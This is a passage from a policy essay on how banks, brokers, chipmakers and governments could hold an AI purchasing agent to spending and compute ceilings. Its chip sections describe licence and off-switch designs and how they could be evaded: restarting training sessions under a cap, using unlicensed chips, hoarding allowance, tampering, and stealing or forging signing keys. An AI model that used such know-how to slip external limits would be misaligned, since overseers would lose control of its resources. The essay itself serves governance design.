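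Little is known about how AP2 works in practice. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) built their own test system for *Beyond the Mandate* because they could find no complete public deployment to study.

### Sharing a wallet and waiting

In a shared digital wallet, a program on a blockchain holds the money and releases it only under rules the key holders have set. Suppose the supplier, the clinics and an accountant each hold one key, and any two of them can change the agent's monthly allowance. Within the allowance, the agent pays sellers with its own key, without anyone's approval. The program rejects any payment that would exceed the allowance.

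To raise the allowance from $500,000 to $800,000, the supplier must sign a proposal and get one more signature. Suppose the rules then require a seven-day wait, during which any key holder can cancel the change. The wait gives the clinics time to object if the accountant has signed too readily. Reductions to the allowance should take effect immediately.

Any two key holders can raise the ceiling, so the device fails if the supplier controls two of the keys. It also fails if two key holders can shorten the wait or replace the third without waiting. PYMNTS reports that 57 percent of surveyed finance chiefs already require two approvals or a confirming call before a payment goes out. But if both approvers work for the supplier, they are no more likely to stop it than one would be.

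### Checking the ceiling when the agent pays

A spending ceiling works only if the check uses the current figure. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government published in August, gives the example of an invented company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. While the agent negotiates with a seller's agent over several days, a manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

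A $14,000 purchase would pass the agent's old check against the $20,000 limit but fail a check against the $10,000 limit at the time of purchase. Relying on an old check would also let the clinics' supplier keep spending under a temporary increase after the clinics had withdrawn it.

A card issuer can avoid applying an outdated ceiling by checking the card's current settings for every request. Signed mandates are more prone to this problem because each one carries its own ceiling, so a mandate for $20,000 still shows that figure after the signer has changed their mind. AP2 recommends keeping an open mandate valid only for as long as the agent needs to finish its task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* suggests recording which version of a permission authorised an action and checking whether anyone has revoked it.

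*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) develops this into a system for trading agents. In one scenario, the system cuts an agent's largest permitted order from $10,000 to $1,000 when markets enter conditions that the evidence for the agent's reliability doesn't cover. Each change in authority starts a new numbered period, and a gateway rejects any order authorised in an earlier one. In a simulation, the gateway did so before the order reached the broker.

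Even a check at payment can come too late. If the agent has already agreed to pay $14,000 and the bank refuses the payment, the company may be in breach of its contract with the seller. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agent confirm its authority before it commits to the deal, and that the marketplace allow a cooling-off period. An outside holder of the ceiling needs a check before the agent commits as well as one at payment, and a payment firm on its own can usually carry out only the second.

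### Moving the power outside

All four arrangements can refuse a payment. In ordinary use, none of them has to stop the supplier from raising the ceiling.

| Arrangement | What blocks a payment | Who can raise the ceiling | What would bind the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | The issuer's check of the card's settings | The supplier's administrator | The issuer acts only with the clinics' consent |
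| Prefunded balance | Too little money left | Anyone who can add money | Only the clinics can add money |
| AP2 mandate | The credential provider's check of the signed limits | Whoever signs the mandate | The provider rejects larger budgets that the clinics have not signed |
| Shared wallet | The program's monthly allowance | Enough of the key holders | The supplier holds too few keys to act alone |

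The card networks' rules help a little. Visa and Mastercard have both issued rules or guidance on agents' purchases. According to a legal article on Mondaq, Visa requires platforms that let users buy through agents to register, verify each user's instructions, keep records and enforce controls that match what the user delegated. If the clinics count as the supplier's users, the supplier must respect their ceiling, and the network would probably fine it for failing to. But a company that runs an agent with its own money can delegate as much as it likes, because it is its own user.

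Something firmer would need a contract between the supplier, the clinics and the payment firm. It might provide that:

- the payment firm will not raise a ceiling without written consent from the clinics' representative;
- the supplier can lower a ceiling at any time, with effect from the next payment;
- an increase lapses after 30 days unless the representative renews it, and silence counts as a refusal;
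- the payment firm reimburses the clinics if it approves a payment above the ceiling without that consent;
- nobody can change these terms, replace the representative or give the agent another card or account at the firm without the same consent.

The clinics have to be parties to the contract, because otherwise the supplier and its bank could rewrite it without them. The supplier could still open an account at another bank, which is a weakness of any ceiling that covers only one bank or payment firm.

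Without the reimbursement term, American law would leave the bank with little to lose. According to Mondaq, a customer who hands payment credentials to someone else, human or AI, is generally responsible for the resulting payments unless the bank broke its own security procedures or knew that the customer had withdrawn permission. Business customers and their banks can agree on those procedures in advance, and a payment made under them in good faith usually binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. A bank that let the supplier's administrator raise the ceiling would therefore have followed its procedures and owed the clinics nothing.

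American lenders commonly use similar contracts, called "deposit account control agreements", under which a borrower's bank agrees to follow the lender's instructions about the borrower's account. The bank would want a fee for the extra work, but the supplier would accept costs of up to $500,000 to make a promise its clients believe.

### Brokers already hold their customers' limits

American stockbrokers have worked under a stricter arrangement since the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in November 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers send orders there under the broker's identity. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker must have controls designed to reject orders that would take a customer over a preset credit limit. The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and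 exclusive control" and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

The rule has three narrow exceptions. A broker that routes orders between markets on an exchange's behalf needs only the controls against mistaken orders. A broker can delegate certain legal compliance checks, but not credit limits, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out, though the first broker remains responsible. The SEC can also exempt a broker by order if it finds that this serves the public interest.

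SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that only the broker providing access can adjust a customer's credit limit during the day; even a sister company cannot. The broker may use another firm's software if that firm is independent of the customer, and regulators consider any business relationship that might interfere, not just formal ownership. The broker must also be ready to justify the limit it chose.

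Under a similar rule for agents, a deployer could request a higher ceiling through its card issuer's website but could not set one, and it could not use a card issuer it owned. The broker rule is therefore a good precedent for having a party independent of the deployer control the ceiling. It gives less assurance that this party would ever refuse an increase, because it lets the broker raise a limit whenever its business judgement supports doing so.

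### How Morgan Stanley raised a limit nobody had asked it to raise

Morgan Stanley gave a smaller broker, Rochdale Securities, access to the market with a daily limit of $200 million, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2014). On 25 October 2012, a Rochdale employee, David Miller, had an order purportedly for 1,625 Apple shares and fraudulently bought 1,625,000, hoping to share in the profit if the price rose. About 860,200 of those shares, worth roughly $525 million, went through Morgan Stanley.

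The limit was "hard", meaning Morgan Stanley's software would not release an order above it. The firm's staff raised it to $500 million at about 12:39 p.m. and to $750 million at about 3:23 p.m. Miller had not asked for either increase and did not know he was near the limit. The Morgan Stanley employee handling the account noticed, confirmed with him that the orders were not mistakes, and asked a supervisor sitting nearby for a higher limit, but nobody told Rochdale.

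Morgan Stanley's procedure normally involved three people, including one supervisor to enter an increase and another to confirm it. The firm had given them no criteria for deciding. For the reason, they chose "trading style" from a menu, as their colleagues most often did. Staff also cleared 20 warnings about individual orders within seconds of receiving them. One of the supervisors who confirmed the increases thought the limits existed mainly to catch typing errors.

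Apple's share price fell, and Rochdale lost about $5.3 million. Rochdale had closed by around February 2013. Morgan Stanley paid a $4 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In announcing the penalty, the SEC (2014) called brokers "important gatekeepers".

In its order, the SEC blames missing guidance and doesn't accuse anyone of chasing commissions. The order concerns one firm, and regulators publish cases about increases that went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often brokers refuse. But the SEC does note that Morgan Stanley produced no record of ever refusing to raise this kind of limit when a customer's order exceeded it. The software worked as designed, but the people who could change the limit still raised it twice in an afternoon because they had no reason to hesitate. A contract for the clinics' supplier should therefore list the grounds for an increase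 and require the holder to record its refusals as well as its approvals.

### Why an issuer might be too willing

Card issuers have a more direct reason to agree to a higher ceiling, because they usually receive a fee on each purchase. Suppose the fee is 1 percent, an invented figure. If the supplier's ceiling rises from $500,000 to $5 million a month and the agent always spends the full amount, purchases increase by $54 million a year and the issuer collects $540,000 more in fees. The issuer gains from agreeing even if nobody offers it anything, so the cost of winning its consent, in the terms used earlier, is below zero.

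An issuer that lends the money has a reason to worry about whether the supplier can repay, as a lender does before waiving a condition of a loan. Prefunding protects the clinics from debt, but it also removes the issuer's main reason to be careful, because the issuer loses nothing if the agent spends the balance badly.

Australia has had to restrain card issuers that were too keen to raise their customers' limits. In 2011 it banned unsolicited written offers of higher limits unless the customer had agreed in advance to receive them. According to Banking Day's *Credit card rules to be overhauled*, a later government consultation paper found that issuers had avoided the ban by making offers over the phone or online. In 2018 Parliament passed a new ban that covers every form of communication and removes the exemption for customers who had consented, according to the explanatory statement (Australian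 Government, 2018).

The Australian Treasury's *Protecting Aussies from predatory credit card practices* (2017) justified the reforms as protection from behaviour that "seeks to make a quick buck from people's misfortune" and worsens their financial hardship. According to SBS, Scott Morrison, then the treasurer, said excessive limits could lead to cycles of debt.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because Australian issuers were pressing higher limits on people who had not asked for them, whereas the clinics' supplier will request the increase itself. A ban on unsolicited offers would not stop it from applying. The Australian Government's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Banking Measures No. 1) Act 2018* (2018) also deals with when a credit limit increase is "unsuitable", which is more relevant here. It requires issuers to assess whether the customer could repay the whole limit within a set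 period, so they have a test to apply even when the customer is eager for the increase. An equivalent test for agents would have to cover harm to the clinics and to other buyers, because a supplier may be able to repay every dollar and still leave a region without gloves.

These incentives are a good reason to divide the job. The payment firm would keep the running total and refuse payments above the ceiling, which it does well. The clinics' representative, who earns nothing from the agent's spending, would decide on increases. If the payment firm must make that decision itself, the clinics could pay it a flat annual fee to give up its percentage. It would then no longer profit from each extra dollar spent, although it might still worry about losing the supplier's account to a bank more willing to raise the ceiling.

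## The view that chips should enforce compute budgets

A bank can limit what an agent spends because the money has to pass through it, but usually nobody with a reason to object is in a position to limit the agent's computation. The clinics' supplier has promised to hold its agent to 10^20 FLOP a month, but if the supplier raises the setting to 10^21, the chips will run the extra computation.

Some researchers would therefore build the limit into the chips. A signed compute licence is a digitally signed message that lets a chip do a stated amount of work or run until a stated date. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until its owner obtains another. Whoever has the key that signs licences controls the limit, and the allowance lapses unless that party issues a new licence.

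Very few companies can manufacture advanced chips, so a rule imposed on them would eventually reach almost every large deployer. But a deployer may keep the chips in its own building, so the chips' compute meters have to keep working even when the deployer they restrain has physical control of them.

### A licence that runs out

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) develops a minimal version of "offline licensing", an earlier proposal for chips that check their licences without a network connection. Petrie's version is an update to the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs a device.

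Each licence is a file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. A regulator signs it with a private key. The firmware contains the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a validly signed licence for that chip with a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records that number, adds the licensed cycles to a meter and lets the chip run. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip halts until the owner loads a new licence.

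Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Such a licence limits running time, so a deployer that gets more computation out of each cycle gets more out of each licence.

A chip could also be slowed instead of stopped. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from RAND in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. That would make most work impractical, though the owner of a thousand expired chips would still have the computing power of ten working ones.

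Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for a more adjustable way to slow a chip, partly because shutting down a whole chip also stops unrelated work that shares the system. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, and restricted different parts of its memory system. Cutting the chip's shared cache, which holds recently used data, to an eighth of its size slowed prompt processing by as much as 80 percent but barely affected the writing of answers. Making the cache slower to respond did roughly the reverse, mainly slowing the writing of answers. So the hardware can slow these two phases of a model's work by different amounts, but it has no information about which customer or agent the work is for.

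Petrie leaves open who should approve licences but thinks chipmakers probably should not, because they might want to avoid bad publicity from refusing a customer. They could still deliver licences that somebody else had approved. Even then, the chipmaker would keep a good deal of power. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, and the chip accepts new firmware if the chipmaker has signed it, so the chipmaker could replace the key in an update. This makes the chipmaker part of the amendment rule, whether or not anyone intended that.

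### An off-switch in thousands of pieces

If a chip relies on a single firmware check, an attacker who defeats it controls the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes spreading the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as sending a packet of data left or right.

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls is unavailable.
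2. The block generates a fresh 128-bit random number, known as a nonce.
3. The chip's owner passes the number to the authoriser, meaning whoever has the power to approve use.
4. If the authoriser agrees, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
5. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuit and adds a fixed amount to the allowance.
6. Every operation subtracts one. At zero, the block stops working until it receives another valid licence.

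The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because the block will require a licence for a different number next time. Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches an old one at about 10^-25, assuming a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licences per block per day for five years. Those assumptions give 3.65 trillion licences, a tenth of the paper's total, so the real chance is even smaller.

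Starting from zero matters because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. With this design, a stolen chip, or one whose owner has lost approval, stops without a signal when its allowance runs out.

Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, most of them for the circuit that checks signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, another common AI chip. Ansari thinks 40,000 would barely be enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even if each block needed four times as many, 10,000 blocks would use 2 percent of the chip's transistors. Complicating the rest of the chip's design seems a more serious drawback, and Petrie acknowledges that a faulty block could stop legitimate work.

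To defeat the off-switch, an attacker would have to disable most of its blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. This reverses the usual problem in security, where engineers have to defend every weak point and an attacker needs to find only one.

However, the off-switch measures compute only crudely. Each block counts only the operations that pass through it, and that count may not match the FLOP someone wants to limit. Petrie leaves to future work licences that cover only particular models or workloads.

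### Counting computation across linked chips

A large model runs on many chips at once, so someone has to combine their compute counts. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip that would monitor the chip's work and apply rules that authorised parties can update. A secure enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering.

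How strong the enclosure must be depends on the promise. If a developer only wants to prove what its chips did last month, tampering only has to leave visible traces. A promise about next month requires an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can bypass the rules, because otherwise the developer could break in openly, accept being caught and keep computing.

The system has to count FLOP without counting the same work twice. In one of Petrie and Aarne's examples, chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. The answer took 3,000 FLOP, but if each chip kept only a running total, A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. They therefore have each chip keep a separate entry for every chip whose work could have influenced its data.

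| Step | Log on chip A | Log on chip B |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| A sends its result and log to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result and log to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A chip that receives a log compares it with its own, keeps the higher figure for each entry and adds any entries it lacks. The computation behind a result is the sum of the entries, here 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes such chips routinely exchange.

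The log records the computation that led to a result, so it can miss work that never contributed to one. If a chip fails at a task several times and sends nothing to other chips, their logs may not include the computation it used. This is a small omission for a cap on the computation used to produce a trained model, but a monthly budget for an agent would have to count the failed attempts too.

### A cap, a delay and ten runs

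A developer could try to evade a FLOP cap by stopping just below it, saving the unfinished model, and loading the file into a new session as if it were ordinary outside data. The new session's count would start from zero and omit the computation already used to train the model.

Petrie and Aarne offer two defences, both based on a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file. In the first, an auditor could inspect the data and sign a statement that people produced it. The auditor would need to tell human writing from a model's, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample. In the second, the system could admit a file only if its fingerprint had been on record for long enough, for example in a public blockchain. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely, as long as the log recorded the total.

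They give the example of a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months. They write that a developer would need 10 restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP by running one session after another. The correct figures are nine restarts and at least 27 months of delay, because the first of the ten sessions doesn't reuse anything and so involves no restart or delay. Thirty months of delay would be right if the finished model also had to wait three months before anyone could load it for use.

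The sessions themselves take time as well. If there are n of them, each lasting r months, with a delay of d months between them, then

total time = n × r + (n − 1) × d

If each chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, 300,000 chips take about ten days to complete a session of 10^26 FLOP. The ten sessions take a little over three months, and the delays bring the total to about 30 months. With 30,000 chips, the sessions take about 32 months, and the delays bring the total to 59. The same rule makes the larger developer's project more than nine times as long and the smaller developer's less than twice as long.

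That arrangement is probably right for a rule aimed at the most powerful models. But the rule only slows a developer down, and one willing to wait can still reach 10^27 without anyone agreeing to a higher cap.

### Changing the rules on chips already in use

Rules written into a chip this year may be wrong in three years. Petrie and Aarne would let authorised parties update the rules if k of n signatories approved, so that no party could impose a change alone. This leaves the problem of choosing the signatories.

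If the authorised parties published an update that halved a FLOP cap, a deployer could keep the old cap by not installing it. This does no harm when chips only provide evidence, because the evidence shows which rules were in force, but it defeats the purpose of a new rule meant to restrain the deployer.

Licences can close this gap if each one specifies the oldest software version that may use it. If version 8 contains the lower cap, the authoriser sets version 8 as the minimum in all new licences, and a chip still running version 7 stops when its current licence ends. The deployer can then delay the change for at most one licence period. Weekly licences allow a shorter delay than three-month ones but make more work for everyone who runs a data centre. For isolated sites, Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links that can carry licences in but no data out.

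The same process can loosen a rule, and an update can even change who approves later updates. Some parts could be permanent. For example, chips could keep a reduced level of performance that no later update can remove, which would offer some protection against misuse of the shutdown power. But if someone finds a security flaw in the permanent part, no one can fix it unless the chips' users cooperate.

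### Getting round the chip's meter

For now, the easiest way to avoid a licensed chip's limits is to use an unlicensed chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) acknowledges that older chips will keep running outside any licensing system for a long time, but argues that the rules only need to cover new chips because older ones will make up a shrinking share of the total. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation was no longer useful for frontier development. The whole transition would therefore take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work.

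A purchasing agent can keep running on old chips for much longer. If its budget rose tenfold, to 10^21 FLOP a month, one chip running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second could supply a month's compute in 29 days. A large model would have to be spread across several chips, but a single second-hand server might be enough, and would cost far less than the $1 million the supplier gains by raising the agent's spending ceiling. Petrie's firmware could bring some existing chips into the system if governments compelled owners to install it or made installation a condition of buying more chips. The purchase condition would work best on companies that expect to keep buying.

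Deployers could also save up allowance for when approvals stop, by storing unused licences or leaving a chip idle. Petrie proposes that chips produce signed evidence that they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more. The random numbers in the later off-switch stop an owner from reusing a licence, but an idle chip that stays switched on can still accumulate allowance. Any unused part of a monthly budget should expire at the end of the month, so the chip also needs a clock that its owner cannot alter.

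Physical tampering is harder. Laboratory tools can edit circuits, but Petrie notes that most can't resolve features as small as those on advanced AI chips, and an attacker would need thousands of precise edits per chip. Ansari separates attackers by their resources. Companies trying to avoid costs would mostly look for flaws in the firmware or licence checks. Well-funded groups in permissive countries could disturb a chip's voltage or study its power use. States could edit circuits directly, but not on thousands of chips, so Ansari worries more about them planting a flaw during design or manufacture.

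Ansari concludes that imperfect protection is enough if it makes evasion cost companies and private groups more than compliance does, and leaves evidence when a state tampers. This applies the earlier condition, which compares the cost of working round the meter with the gain from a higher limit. But much of the protection comes from having to repeat an attack many times. The off-switch's main security goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and a deployer that needs only eight would have to repeat the attack far fewer times.

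Someone who stole a signing key could issue unlimited licences without any tampering. To guard against this, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign, keeping keys in secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. In the firmware design, the chipmaker's own key is just as sensitive, because anyone who has it can sign firmware that never checks for a licence.

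Finally, someone might learn to forge signatures without stealing the private key. The main off-switch design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm and wires both the algorithm and the public key into the chip. This prevents an owner from substituting another key, but it also prevents anyone from replacing a broken algorithm after the chip is sold. Petrie warns that quantum computers might be able to break commonly used algorithms of this kind.

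Petrie's remedy is to give each chip several types of block, some using methods that resist quantum computers and others using no cryptography. Forging one kind of signature would then leave the other blocks locked. In one version, a block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain the 50 bits that the block requests. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the secret and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence, which would take around a year at one guess a second. The remedy is good, provided the chipmaker includes the extra blocks before selling the chip.

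### Designs, products and the law

No chip on sale enforces a compute budget set by an outsider. Ansari reviewed the published proposals in April 2026 and rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. The most relevant ones are listed below.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| A cloud company denies or limits a customer's access to computing | Currently deployable |
| Software checks a chip's location | Near-term |
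| The chip counts FLOP | Requires R&D |
| The chip contains off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Hardware enforces licences | Requires R&D |
| Several parties must sign before a training run begins | Speculative |

"Requires R&D" means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Ansari based the ratings on the literature and took the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed.

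Some of the components already exist. The H100 counts FLOP, but its counters were meant for finding faults and are accessible through firmware. The chip also rejects firmware without a valid signature. Intel has sold processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys them, which is similar to a licence except that the seller wants to grant it.

American legislation focuses on where chips are. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them. A version filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) calls for a mechanism that "permits location verification" before a chip is exported. The bill dates from May 2025 and is now close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress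 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed that year's.

The Act would not set a compute budget for any chip. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) points out that it would not even allow the government to switch off a chip found in the wrong country. The clinics' supplier could multiply its agent's compute budget by a thousand on chips that never moved and still comply. The Senate's original text, published by the US Congress, also called for an assessment, within a year, of further security mechanisms for chips, which might lead to licensing later.

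Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed computer chips, wanted both to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). The Chip Security Act covers only tracking. Infobae reports that next year Foster will propose a stricter law, which would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each chip verify its licence before it connects. This is much closer to offline licensing, but it would control whether a chip may run, while a budget must also limit how much work the chip may do.

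Chipmakers' public statements are a poor guide to what is possible. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia called the Act's requirements potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could meet the requirements, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. According to The Standard, Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its location technology. If it can do that, it could probably require licences too, once it had built a chip that enforces them.

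### One agent among many workloads

The clinics' supplier probably rents its agent's model from another company, whose chips may process requests from many customers at the same time. The agent's monthly budget of 10^20 FLOP would occupy one chip for less than three days. A chip-wide licence large enough for all the customers wouldn't limit this agent, while a smaller one might run out because of other customers' requests and leave the clinics without syringes.

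Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, propose a more specific licence that names a model, a budget, a period and a set of conditions. The chip's hardware would produce evidence of which model ran and how much computing it used. The budget could be measured in FLOP, tokens, running time or calls to outside tools. Counting tool calls would suit a purchasing agent, which cannot place an order without calling a tool.

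However, thousands of agents may use the same model, and a licence for the model would count all their work together. To separate one agent's share, someone has to label each request with the agent that made it. If the supplier does the labelling, it can label the extra negotiations with another agent's name, and the chip will enforce the budget on a total that leaves them out.

The supplier could instead rent chips that run only this agent, with the clinics' representative signing the licences. The count for those chips would then be the agent's count. At an invented price of $2 per chip per hour, a server with eight chips would cost about $140,000 a year and stand idle nearly all the time. The supplier could afford this, since it would accept costs of up to $500,000 for a promise its clients believe. It would still have to promise not to run the agent on other chips, and the licensed chips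 could not enforce that promise.

The company that provides the model is better placed to keep the count, since it already records each customer's use for billing. It could sign a contract like the one proposed for the payment firm, under which only the clinics' representative can approve a higher ceiling. This needs no new hardware, but the provider would have the same conflict of interest as the card issuer, because it earns more when the agent computes more.

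A compute budget is also a poor measure of what the clinics fear. An order for all the surgical gloves in a region takes about as much computation as an order for one box. Chandra and colleagues accept a similar restriction, recommending their system for agents whose operation scales with the computing they receive.

Chip-wide limits make more sense for a frontier developer that assigns 100,000 chips to training a model or running copies of a research agent. Those chips do little else, so their metered total is close to the computing used for that work, and more computing means a more capable model or more copies running. Such a developer also buys many new chips, so it would find it hard to avoid a licensing system for long once manufacturers had built one.

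## The view that governments should set the limits

Only a government can make every AI developer use chips that need a licence. It could also regulate companies directly, by writing limits into law that apply whatever chips they use.

### What a law can do that a promise cannot

The clinics' supplier can lose business if it makes a promise that its rivals have not made. A law that sets the same ceiling for all of them removes that disadvantage, at least among companies that cannot move the work abroad. The law also binds suppliers whose clients would pay too little to make a promise worthwhile. It can also protect people who have no contract with the supplier, such as other buyers of surgical gloves.

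A company can't repeal a law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by following an amendment rule it had written for itself, but changing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. Governments also don't collect a fee on each purchase an agent makes, unlike card issuers.

A law can set a threshold or a ceiling for AI agents, but only a ceiling gives the government control of the limit. If the law set a threshold of $500,000 a month, a supplier whose agent spent more than that would have new duties, such as filing a report or publishing a safety plan, but its agent could keep spending. A ceiling at the same figure would require the supplier to get permission before its agent spent more. The best-known AI laws in Europe and the United States use thresholds.

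### Three laws that count training

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of these thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its provider must then test it for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

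The provider has to notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. It doesn't have to wait for a reply. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from Technology's Legal Edge, explains that the provider can also dispute the classification by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used. The Commission can later order a model off the market, but providers don't need its permission to train a bigger one.

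The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers given to it by the EU's legislators. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within a few months. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission said it might update the threshold so that it continued to single out the most advanced models. Training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros at the time. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

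California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only a new law can change the threshold, though from 2027 a state department must recommend updates every year.

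New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and revenue test, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Illinois has a similar law that adds outside audits.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Computation used in training | Computation used in training, including later changes to the model | Same as California |
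| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| What crossing it triggers | Notice to the AI Office and extra safety duties | Public reports and incident reports, with more duties for large companies | Much the same as California |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The state legislature, by passing a law | The state legislature, by passing a law |
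| Limit on a deployed agent's budget | None | None | None |

The last row matters most here. All three laws count the computation used to make a model, so the computation an agent uses afterwards adds nothing to the total. Even if it did, the supplier's agent would need more than 8,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP at its current 10^20 a month. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, deploy or build on other developers' models. The supplier therefore has no duties under that law and could raise its agent's spending ceiling a hundredfold without having to notify the state.

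### Asking permission to run a reactor harder

American nuclear regulation provides an example of a binding limit. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor, it sets the maximum heat that the core may produce, and the owner needs the NRC's permission to exceed it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Power Uprates for Nuclear Plants* describes the process for getting that permission.

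1. The owner works out whether the plant's pipes, pumps, turbines and safety systems can cope with the extra heat. It may discuss its plans with NRC staff before applying.
2. It applies to amend its operating licence and submits analyses of how the plant would behave in an accident at the higher power.
3. NRC staff check whether the application is ready for a full review.
4. The NRC publishes a notice. Members of the public have 30 days to comment and 60 days to request a hearing, at which they could contest the application. A separate licensing board considers these requests.
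5. Staff review the analyses and send the owner questions. For the largest increases, they usually publish a draft environmental assessment and allow another 30 days for comments. An advisory committee of reactor safety experts also examines some applications.
6. Staff publish a safety evaluation and the NRC announces its decision. Staff can authorise an increase while a hearing is still under way.

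The NRC sorts power increases into three types, and bigger ones get longer reviews. In the table, the current review targets come from the NRC's *Power Uprate Review Readiness*, and the approval counts come from *LWR Fleet Uprate and Capacity Expansion Opportunities*, which Fidlow (2026) produced for a federal research laboratory.

| Type of increase | Size | What usually changes at the plant | Target for the review | Approvals, 1977 to 2021 |
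|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement-based | Under 2% | More precise instruments | 6 months | 73 |
| Stretch | Up to about 7% | Instrument settings, and often some equipment | 9 months | 65 |
| Extended | Up to 20% | Turbines, pumps, generators and transformers | 12 months | 34 |

Reviews often take longer than this. The NRC missed the same targets so regularly that it extended them to 9, 12 and 18 months in 2012, and it restored the shorter ones in 2024. For 12 of the 14 extended increases approved between 2008 and 2014, the median time from application to approval was about 20 months. The fastest took nearly 16 months, and approval for the Monticello plant in Minnesota took five years. The most recent approval, for a 1.6 percent increase at Millstone 3 in Connecticut, took just under a year.

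### What the NRC approved, refused and held up

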